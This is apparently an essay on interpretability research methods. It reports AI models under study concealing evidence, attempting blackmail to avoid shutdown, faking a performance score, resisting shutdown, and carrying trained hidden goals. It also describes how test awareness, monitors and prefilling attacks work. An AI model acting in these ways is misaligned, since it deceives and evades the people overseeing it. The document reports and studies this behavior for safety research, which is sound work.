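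Jack Lindsey's team, curious how the model would act if it took the situation as real, made some steering vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair described the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation, first as an AI undergoing a test through a simulated conversation and then as an AI having a conversation. Other vectors were features from a sparse autoencoder. One of these, which the team labeled "fake or suspicious content", had grown more active on honeypots over the course of training. While the model ran, the researchers replaced its activations *h* with

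*h* − α*v*

where *v* is the vector and α sets the strength. A very small α changes nothing and a very large one produces gibberish, so they adjusted it by hand, looking for the largest effect on behavior that left the text coherent.

Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some had no effect on its behavior, most of the others raised the rate of misbehavior to between 1% and 5%, and the most effective raised it to 8% or 9%. In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the evidence without leaving a log. The model normally refused, but with the testing vector subtracted, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect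 behavior even when the model doesn't express it.

A strong enough push in any direction might disrupt good behavior, so the team also tried ten random features, scaled to the same size as the others, and found that they produced no misbehavior. The vectors may also have represented something besides awareness of tests, which is harder to rule out. Suppose that *v* = *a* + *b*, where *a* represents being in a test and *b* represents behaving ethically. Subtracting *v* would remove both, and the model would misbehave even if it would have acted well in a real situation. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompts used to derive the vectors mention neither good nor bad behavior. But if the model learned in training that tests call for good behavior, its representation of a test could include some of *b* even when the prompt doesn't mention ethics.

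Model organisms may help with this problem because their makers can know how the models act when they do not suspect a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with models that the researchers trained to act differently during evaluations.

The 8% figure also needs care because it is the highest result from several vectors, at strengths the team had tuned to produce visible effects. The same treatment raised misbehavior from zero to one or a few cases on 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, and misbehavior stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's improvement and that the rest was probably real. It also noted that the effect need not involve deliberate deception, since noticing a test might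 remind the model of its principles.

The study was immediately useful in practice because it was part of a pre-release audit. Google DeepMind points to a reason a fixed target would have been awkward. The obvious subtask was to stop the model from talking about tests, and several vectors did that completely without leading to any blackmail. A team that aimed only to complete the subtask could have stopped there and missed the result.

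Still, the work had a practical purpose. The researchers were checking a product before its launch, and they already knew which measurement they distrusted. Their problem came from the audit, but they were free to explore different ways of approaching it.

The study also relied more on earlier basic research than some accounts suggest. Sparse autoencoders, which came out of the more ambitious program of reverse engineering, helped the team see what had changed during training. In longer simulated conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" feature was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of worrying behavior. Nanda told an audience that the work had succeeded through very simple methods and that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for it, which fairly describes the best vector for the honeypots but not the whole study.

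### How Jack Lindsey's team works

Another project under Lindsey began with the vaguer question of what the Assistant is. Christina Lu led the work through MATS, a program that pairs newer researchers with mentors. The team spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. Eventually they looked at the first principal component of a set of activations, the direction along which the set varies most, and it seemed to correspond to the Assistant.

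The discovery suggested practical questions that nobody had begun with. Holding a model's activity along this direction at a high value might make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules and less likely to flatter people, but it might also reduce the model's abilities. As of December 2025, the study was unpublished and its practical value still had to be tested. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have made no progress if the team had tried to find a task first. Under DeepMind's own time limit of two weeks and one extension, the team might well have stopped too early.

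Lindsey usually picks an interesting question or a strange behavior and tries everything on it. The team examines features, trains probes, steers the model, and writes the opening words of its answers to see how it continues. They follow whatever looks promising until they understand what is going on. They can often then turn the insight into a practical task, which serves only as a final check.

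A final check can still catch a mistaken explanation, but Lindsey gives up an early warning. A team that looks for a task only after two months may learn then that it has found nothing, and until then it has to rely on its own judgment. DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually good at this kind of work and credits its taste in choosing which leads to pursue.

### Two discoveries by other MATS researchers

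Google DeepMind's researchers have supervised exploratory projects too. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucination, in which a model confidently states invented facts. While looking through sparse autoencoder features, they came across some that responded to whether the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

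That result alone would be weak, because many vectors can interfere with a model's tendency to say "I don't know". It is stronger because Obeso and Ferrando had found the features through a search that made no reference to refusing questions. Lindsey and colleagues later described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline. This work did not lead directly to a cure for hallucination. Although the research started from a practical problem, Google DeepMind values Obeso and Ferrando's study mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for.

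Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin asked what changes when developers train a model to reason at length. They compared the model's predictions before and after this training, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Large differences were rare and mostly fell at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the model goes back over its work. The original model could continue reasonably well after "Wait" but was bad at judging when to say it. Venhoff and Arcuschin then had the original model write the text while the reasoning model signaled when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody needed the combined model as a product, and the researchers thought of it only as a way to test an idea they already had.

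### The J-space

The best recent example for defenders of exploration is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which began with a question about human consciousness. People can describe some of what their brains are doing, such as planning the afternoon, but not the processing that keeps them upright. According to global workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many parts of the brain can access. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether Claude has anything similar. They started by looking for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it.

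Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says now or later in the text. For each layer they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

where *h* is the layer's activation at one position and *h*′ is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position. They averaged over positions in a thousand texts, so that *J* reflects a general tendency and not the demands of one sentence. Leaving aside a rescaling step, *WJh* then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, where *W* is the model's own final step for turning activations into scores. The tokens with the highest scores form a readable list. The J-space consists of the activation patterns that a few of these word directions can produce when added together.

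The team found that the patterns did more than prepare words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the readout although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, but it continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout, the model's scores on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but its grammar and recall of facts from a passage remained good.

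The same July 2026 paper also included practical uses. Gurnee and colleagues again studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it a scenario in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments and ran the scenario 180 times. The model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or about 7%, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

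This result agrees well with the earlier audit, which used a different method. Some doubt remains about what the vectors represent, because a direction for "fake" or "sham" may also be related to honesty.

The same lens showed signs of hidden aims in models that researchers had trained to have them, including the one from an earlier hidden-goal audit. In a second such model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words like "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the readout at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests. Such words almost never appeared in an unmodified model's readout. However, they had already appeared earlier in training, when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet practiced it. A monitor based on these words might therefore flag a model that represents the topic of cheating but has no plan to cheat.

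Some of the other examples show less practical gain than they seem to. During Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. This is useful evidence about intent, but anyone who read the log of the model's actions could already see the edit. The lens would help more with misconduct that leaves no visible trace, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practiced misbehavior might bypass the J-space altogether.

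The most original application was a training method that follows from the theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts. The team interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards it behaved less dishonestly in uninterrupted tasks. Removing the new "honest" and "integrity" patterns mostly undid the improvement. The prediction could easily have failed, and the method would have been hard to think of without the earlier finding.

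Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recount Lindsey's remark that the team had looked for representations the model could report and found that the same ones were widely available for reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the work a landmark but note several differences from the brain. Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model, so at least part of the result does not depend on Anthropic's tools or on Claude.

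### Improvements to the models themselves

Outside safety, the examples go back further. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a linguist at Stanford, lists several in answer to the complaint that the field has not improved anything. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what activated the parts of an image classifier, used it to find weaknesses in a leading design, and built a better one. Researchers studying vision models noticed that the models were using unimportant patches of an image as scratch space, and improved their performance by giving them spare tokens, known as registers, to use instead. Potts also credits better methods of steering language models to a theory of cause and effect inside networks.

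Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, including studies of how models track word order, which helped models handle much longer texts. Including this work makes the list longer but weakens it as support for curiosity-driven research, since much of the analysis came from engineers trying to fix a limitation they had already noticed.

Induction heads are the most important example for the first reply. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", they help the model predict "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs". Anthropic researchers identified them in 2021 in tiny two-layer models, the sort of artificial setting that Google DeepMind now holds to a higher standard. Potts says the discovery led to better state space models, a rival design that processes text while keeping a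 running summary of fixed size, and names H3 and BASED. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) go further in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, saying the discovery directly influenced Mamba, the best-known model of this type.

The H3 and Mamba papers both use a small copying test named after induction heads, so the influence is real. How much credit induction heads deserve is disputable, because researchers had been testing networks on similar recall tasks since at least 2014, and the designers might have noticed the weakness anyway. Even so, the episode fits the claim that concepts come before benchmarks. Researchers studying a toy model out of curiosity described a mechanism, and about a year later others were using a test based on it to compare designs.

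Orgad and colleagues describe a similar sequence. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers work like a memory, in which one set of weights recognizes a pattern and another supplies the associated content. Geva's group did not recommend any particular use. Starting in 2022, other researchers built on the idea to edit individual facts in a model without retraining it.

Most of these improvements made models more capable, which does not necessarily make them safer. Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that he still had no safety success to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering that year, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible for it. The Sonnet audit, which appeared less than two months after Potts's statement, comes closer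 to what he wanted, although it corrected a measurement and did not repair the model.

### How often the research changed what people built

A list of successes doesn't show how typical they are. In 2024, Marius Mosbach and colleagues tried to find out by examining how other papers cite interpretability research. According to Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, people cite the work, but its influence is mostly conceptual. Most citations don't credit it with changing how the citing researchers trained, designed or evaluated a model.

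This is better evidence about the field than anyone's list of favorites, though it predates the Sonnet audit and the J-space. It is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because most citations of any research paper acknowledge an idea without changing anything. Citations can also miss influence if engineers absorb a concept and forget its source. A low typical rate of influence does little to weaken the argument that rare successes justify many failures.

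Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is essential, and their examples show why. But they describe the successful cases as a fairly small part of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, meaning useful for decisions outside the field, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who objected that the work was not actionable enough.

In the clearest successes, the discovery was first used in the same paper or within about a year. This seems to answer the worry that free exploration produces useful results too slowly for people who expect powerful AI soon. But the field is little more than a decade old, so a list of its successes can't yet include discoveries that take decades to become useful.

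### Missing failures and rare access

Researchers seldom write up explorations that led nowhere, so the published record leaves out the failures, as do the stories about Newton and Darwin. Five published successes might have come from ten projects or from two hundred. Nanda thinks most possible research directions are unfruitful, which is why he wants people to fail fast. Task-driven research has the same gap, since people also drop proxy tasks they cannot solve, but its researchers at least have a score that shows when a project is going badly.

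The histories are also tidier than the projects were. Google DeepMind calls its accounts of the MATS projects stylized. It also thinks the Assistant project might have failed if it had started with a task. This is a guess, since nobody tried it, but it carries some weight because it comes from people who are arguing for tasks.

A more serious limit is that Lindsey's team, which had five members at the end of 2025, works under conditions that few others have. Its members are among the first people to look inside each new Claude model, and they can read private records of its training. Almost any line of inquiry may turn up something new in a model that nobody has explored, and with so much to find, the team has less need for strict deadlines. DeepMind thinks this access and the team's good judgment justify relaxing its rules on curiosity, but doubts that the same applies to many other researchers.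 A graduate student studying a public model that hundreds of people have already examined cannot expect to make discoveries as quickly.

Separating the effect of the method from that of the access would require another team with similar access that worked differently. The closest case is DeepMind's study of transcripts from the training of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers read the transcripts and found some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". They report that the work was much less productive before they had a distant goal in mind. But in his talk, Nanda cited the same transcripts as an example of how exploring without much of a plan turns up interesting things.

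## The reply that downstream tasks can reward shallow methods

People favor downstream tasks because a wrong explanation should fail when somebody tries to use it. Defenders of deeper research answer that a shallow method can pass the same test without explaining anything, and that researchers who follow the scores will then work on the shallow method. This reply depends on tasks being less reliable tests than they appear, and unlike the argument from Galileo and Darwin, it does not need curiosity to have large or unpredictable benefits.

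### How a score comes to favor a shallow method

The process has four steps:

1. In the test data, some easily detected cue tends to occur together with the property that researchers care about.
2. The score counts only right and wrong answers, so a method that detects the cue earns the same credit as one that detects the property.
3. The cue is cheaper or easier to detect, so the method that relies on it wins.
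4. Researchers refine the winner and drop its rivals, and may not notice the mistake until they meet cases in which the cue and the property come apart.

Suppose researchers who want to detect a language model's lies collect 1,000 of its answers, half of them lies. They got most of the lies by putting the model under pressure, so urgent wording in the prompt matches the correct label in 95% of cases. One method detects only urgent wording and scores 95%. Another uses a noisy signal in the activations that tracks the intent to deceive, and it scores 92% regardless of the wording. The researchers choose the first method, then use it in a setting where urgent prompts lead to honest answers as often as to lies. Its accuracy drops to 50%, while the second method would still have scored 92%.

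Combining the two methods would not have improved the score. They disagree on 12.2% of the test cases, and the cue is right in about 62% of those disagreements (7.6% of all test cases). Anyone who wanted the best score would therefore always follow the cue and ignore the better detector.

The cue was wrong in 50 of the 1,000 test cases. The cue-reader got none of those right, while the other method got about 46 right. A researcher could have seen this difference by scoring those cases separately, but would have had to suspect the cue first. If the cue had been right every time, no analysis of the same data could have told the two methods apart.

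This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. In the example, the score was misleading even before anyone aimed at it. Aiming at it makes the problem worse, because researchers who try a hundred variants on one test will keep whichever fits the test's quirks. Google DeepMind gives this warning in its own case for proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only open admissions in a model's written reasoning, such as "I should lie now", could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

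*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* extends the worry from single methods to the whole field. It distinguishes progress in understanding a model from improvement in a chosen number. Work on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting, but the pragmatic approach judges both by the same number. The essay predicts that improving this number will become the only progress anyone recognizes. Its main example is the natural-language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate Claude's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that users cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the text may describe things that are not there. The autoencoder is a good example of a tool that might be useful without providing much understanding. It is weaker evidence that scores displace better research, because the essay doesn't identify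 any project that was displaced.

A task can also fail to reward a method that captures something real. In 2025 Marks complained that interpretability researchers had often chosen downstream tasks on which their methods were unlikely to be especially useful. Some had tested whether classifiers that use only a few sparse autoencoder features generalize better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes do. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not outperform the probes, so a poor result on this test is only weak evidence of how good the split is.

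### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-documented case involves Marks's own work. In 2024 he and his colleagues introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to show that sparse autoencoders could do something useful. They wanted a classifier that could tell whether a short professional biography described a nurse or a professor. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every example correctly by learning gender. In the test data gender and profession were unrelated.

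The classifier was a probe on the activations of Pythia-70m, a very small language model. To apply SHIFT, the researchers found the autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier's accuracy, inspected them by hand, and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. They could then train the classifier further on the same biased data, without needing any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

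Tim Hua checked how this worked in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025). The table gives the results on the test data. "Worst group" is the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier was least accurate.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training data, no correction | 63% | not given |
| SHIFT, ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 76% |
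| Ablating only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablating only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% | not given |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Balanced training data | 93% | not given |

The embedding features come from the point where the model has turned each token into numbers but has not yet combined it with its neighbors. A feature there can respond to the word "she" but not to an idea of gender inferred from context. Ten such features produced most of SHIFT's effect, and for the worst group they did much better than the other 45. Hua then deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, without using the autoencoders. At the layer SHIFT used, this did somewhat worse than SHIFT with further training, and at an earlier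 layer it did equally well. The rule was crude and left in first names and words like "mother". With another model, Hua got 92.7% from the embeddings alone, so the task hardly requires a language model.

Hua blamed the dataset, not SHIFT. Marks agreed with the criticism and separated two things that a downstream task can show. One is whether a method works as its designers intended. SHIFT could have failed because ablation left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it, but it did not. The other is whether the method beats simpler ones, and here SHIFT did not. Marks thinks people underrate this second question. If SHIFT succeeds here by doing much the same thing as word deletion, it may also fail on the harder problems where a defender might say word deletion would obviously fail.

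In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), Marks said he would worry that SHIFT was "fancy token deletion" until somebody found a task where SHIFT succeeded and deleting tokens failed. He still sees a conceptual case for SHIFT, because very few methods can remove a known cue without examples that separate the cue from the target.

A later project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by Google DeepMind, gives this case some support. They tried to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several failures, they found they could do this by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training. The method prevented emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. No list of words would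 remove that problem. However, the method is only related to SHIFT, not the same.

The SHIFT case gives the reply mixed support. As the reply predicts, a good score made a method look deeper than anyone had shown it to be. But word deletion is a good answer to the task as stated, and a person who only needs to sort these biographies fairly should use it. The score was misleading only when taken as evidence about harder problems, such as separating what a user wants from what merely looks good to the user. Hua also exposed the weakness by running the same task with a simpler baseline, as supporters of downstream tasks recommend.

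### Three levels of comparison

Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration, which differ in difficulty. In a "fair fight", a method has to beat other methods that work under the same restrictions. If a technique for making a model more honest uses the model's activations and some data about honesty, its rivals include telling the model to be honest, putting the data in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the data. In a "no holds barred" contest, rival methods may also use whatever the restrictions withheld. For the biographies, this could mean writing new ones about male nurses and female professors, and Marks is sure that SHIFT would lose to a classifier trained on those. An "in the wild" demonstration concerns a problem that people actually face.

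Marks asks other researchers only for fair fights. Winning one is evidence that an insight is real, and he thinks this provides most of the benefit even if the task is a toy. But a win doesn't show that the fight's restrictions will ever apply in practice. A no-holds-barred win would show that a practical person should choose the method, and success in the wild would show that there is a real need for it. Marks thinks arguments about which problems future systems will pose can partly replace such demonstrations.

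Deleting words turned out to work at least as well as SHIFT, and the comparison is fair because deleting words requires nothing that SHIFT's users lacked. When Marks's team published SHIFT, they had compared it with the only reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks now says that a method should beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of. That is the right standard, but every win is provisional because nobody can be certain of having met it.

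The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to the harder levels. The obvious alternative to steering was to write more realistic tests. But the model could recognize text written by a language model, which according to Google DeepMind rules out most low-effort ways of producing them. The team could not think of another method it expected to do better. Steering solved a real problem here, but it was a shallow method, since the winning vector explained almost nothing about how the model recognizes a test.

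None of the three levels fully protects against methods that rely on cues. The urgent-wording detector would win a fair fight on its own test data, and would probably also win with no holds barred. A trial in the wild would expose its reliance on the cue only if the cue failed there.

### Tasks that test understanding

Google DeepMind advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own proxy tasks. They should ask how a method could do well on the task without advancing the real goal, try the method on different kinds of data, and replace the task if it stops tracking the goal. In the invented example, a second batch of lies collected without pressure would have reversed the ranking. Researchers can also add artificial restrictions. For example, to imitate a future in which people cannot understand a superhuman model's outputs, they might agree not to read the current model's outputs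 and to show them only to a weaker model. The team recommends waiting on a few problems. For example, it considers deception by models that reason in vectors instead of words extremely important, but thinks too little is known about such models to study it productively now.

Like the controls that researchers use against illusory findings, these precautions only guard against failures that somebody has already imagined. A more direct answer to the reply is to design tasks that measure understanding itself. For example, one team can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask other researchers, who do not know the goal, to discover it.

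Shallow methods can do well even at finding hidden goals. In the study that Google DeepMind cites, the investigators received a dataset containing a small fraction of suspicious documents that had been used to create the goal. The DeepMind team says some solutions amounted to an elaborate semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, but it still thinks the study taught people something about finding hidden goals. Marks, who led the study, mainly concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realized.

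Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured understanding by prediction in *Would This Change Your Answer?* For example, if Google's Gemma model makes a coding error because misleading parameter names confuse it, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. They built an automated system that ran each prompt 30 times, picked out unexpected behaviors, and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find what caused each one. They then showed another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. In some versions, the predictor could also use a tool that reads activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.

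No tool improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictors, despite the researchers' considerable efforts to make better use of the tools. The readouts did sometimes help. For example, one from the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as probably generating a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor see that the parameter names were the cause. In other cases the readouts missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor. They usually described the feature of the prompt and the behavior, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

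The result weakens the claim that pursuing higher scores must come at the expense of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* had criticized natural-language autoencoders for providing too little understanding, and they also received no credit on this task, which was designed to measure understanding. But the best predictors may have relied on general knowledge of how language models behave rather than any account of what happened inside Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and both improved substantially, even on a kind of edit absent from their training. These models scored higher on a test of understanding although no person understood them any better. Such predictions could be very useful, but they show that a model can do well even on this test without anyone finding a mechanism.

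### When reading and prompting are enough

The DeepMind team also replies that finding a simple method that works is a result. Its main example is the study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. Palisade had reported similar behavior in several models, and one possible explanation was a drive to survive.

In the experiments described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the model fetches math problems one at a time with a command. On the third use, it learns that using the command again will shut it down before it has submitted its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it used the command again immediately, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure to comply. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the instructions included a warning that a shutdown might come and an order to allow it, the model complied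 84% of the time.

In the remaining 16%, the model's written reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the task or save its work. In 89% of these failures, it also raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. When the team rewrote the instructions to put shutdown first, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. Compliance was also 100% under the original instructions if the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

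The new instructions also told the model to keep using the command, because it had sometimes done nothing, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown. The strict definition counted that misunderstanding as resistance, so clearing it up may account for some of the improvement. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the environment, which the team took as further evidence that the behavior depends heavily on wording.

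The study established that the environment does not provide good evidence of a survival drive. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that their instructions would work elsewhere. They say they once thought that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous, but no longer do. Their approach depends on written reasoning that people can read, which future models may not reliably produce.

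One commenter objected that the study left the important question open. The commenter argued that the model saw that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and acted on that, and that it obeyed the clearer prompt only because explicit orders currently outweigh such reasoning. A team member replied that explaining the results requires only this reasoning about a single task, not a general drive to survive that would carry over from one task to the next. The commenter answered that reasoning about single tasks was the worry, because being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal.

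Both accounts predict the behavior that the researchers observed, so more experiments with the same prompts would not distinguish between them. Defenders of deeper methods can reasonably say that examining the mechanism would help here. Another reader came closest to proposing a way to do this, but the suggested method is also fairly simple. It would involve looking for an "avoid shutdown" direction in the activations and checking whether certain prompts strengthen it.

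### Today's models or model organisms

Everyone in this debate accepts that current tasks are proxies for future ones, but they disagree about which proxies are best. Google DeepMind prefers real behavior in current models. One commenter on its framework argued for model organisms instead, because researchers can already identify ways in which future systems will differ from today's. The commenter expects those systems to be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation, and possibly scheming against the people who test them.

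The commenter's example was prefilling, in which a researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling is currently one of the best ways to extract secrets, but the commenter expects it to work less well as models become more capable and coherent. A contest on today's models could therefore favor prefilling over methods that read activations, only for prefilling to fail soon afterward. Researchers could test this now by training a model to know about prefilling attacks. This training would remove the model's naivety in advance, which corresponds to the cue in the invented example.

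A member of the DeepMind team accepted model organisms for narrow tests of this kind, but doubted that discoveries made by freely exploring one would apply elsewhere. The commenter agreed that free exploration belongs on real models, but still thought method developers should work more with model organisms. The team member would choose a real model whenever it shows a good version of the future problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did with its awareness of being tested.

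Karvonen and colleagues provide some evidence for DeepMind's caution. They chose three tools that had each helped investigators in earlier games with fine-tuned models, but none helped with behaviors that had arisen naturally. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave strong traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. A tool that detects these traces will do well on a model fine-tuned this way but may find nothing comparable in an ordinary model.

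Marks has described a similar quirk in the model with the hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. His team had trained the model on many invented documents about those errors. Given an empty prompt, it wrote about the errors in 2.4% of its texts, which Marks calls purely an artifact of how his team made the model.

Artifacts can also make a method look worse than it is. Marks's team tried adding random noise to the same model's activations to get it to reveal its secret goal. At the best setting, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% normally. Marks warned against concluding much from this result, because the team had trained the model hard not to discuss its goal. The model may have avoided the subject automatically, whereas one that keeps a secret by reasoning about it might be easier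 to disrupt.

Studying real behavior has a different drawback, because researchers seldom know its true cause. Karvonen and colleagues got around this by editing the prompt and observing what happened, but anyone who can do that does not need an interpretability tool to predict the result. They point out that Anthropic mostly uses such tools where this check is not available, for example to judge whether a model believed it was allowed to bypass a restriction. The natural behaviors they studied were also simpler than those in Anthropic's audits, and mostly involved things like coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Even so, they do not find it encouraging that the tools gave no help where the answers were simple and checkable. For secrets and hidden goals, model organisms are often the only way to get a known answer to check against, so researchers have good reason to keep building them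 despite the artifacts.

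## How interpretability methods fared against simple baselines

The best-documented comparisons with simple baselines concern sparse autoencoders, which took up much of the field's effort after 2023. Between January and March 2025, three groups tested them against simpler methods at detecting a property of a text or steering a model toward a topic, and the simpler methods performed better each time. Other researchers set the harder task of discovering what a model had learned to hide, and the results there are more mixed.

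### Recognizing harmful requests

Google DeepMind's team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with anything outside interpretability. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on one attempt to use them, to detect harmful requests from users. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign of a harmful request. They compared it with a sparse probe, which could use only a few of an autoencoder's features.

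The researchers expected the sparse probe to handle unfamiliar prompts better. A linear probe can pick up on many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and a probe with only a handful of meaningful features should pick up on fewer. The researchers trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a harmful request past a model's defenses, but the test set used different ones. Both also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming question in capital letters.

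The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

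The problem was partly that the autoencoder had discarded information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by nearly 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the loss.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realized that all their harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, because a probe trained on the original data might have relied on question marks and failed on the unfamiliar prompts.

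Smith and colleagues paused basic research on sparse autoencoders because of several disappointing results, some of them from other groups, but kept using the method as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Other teams continued the research, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new variety of sparse autoencoder in June 2026.

### A hundred more datasets

A single task might have happened to suit the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had run on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The study again used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

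To avoid picking a probe that scored well by chance among hundreds, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses one of five ordinary methods for each task using separate validation data. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether test scores improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

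The researchers had expected autoencoders to do better in difficult conditions, where a good set of concepts might make up for bad data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, an ordinary linear probe generally did better. One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea.

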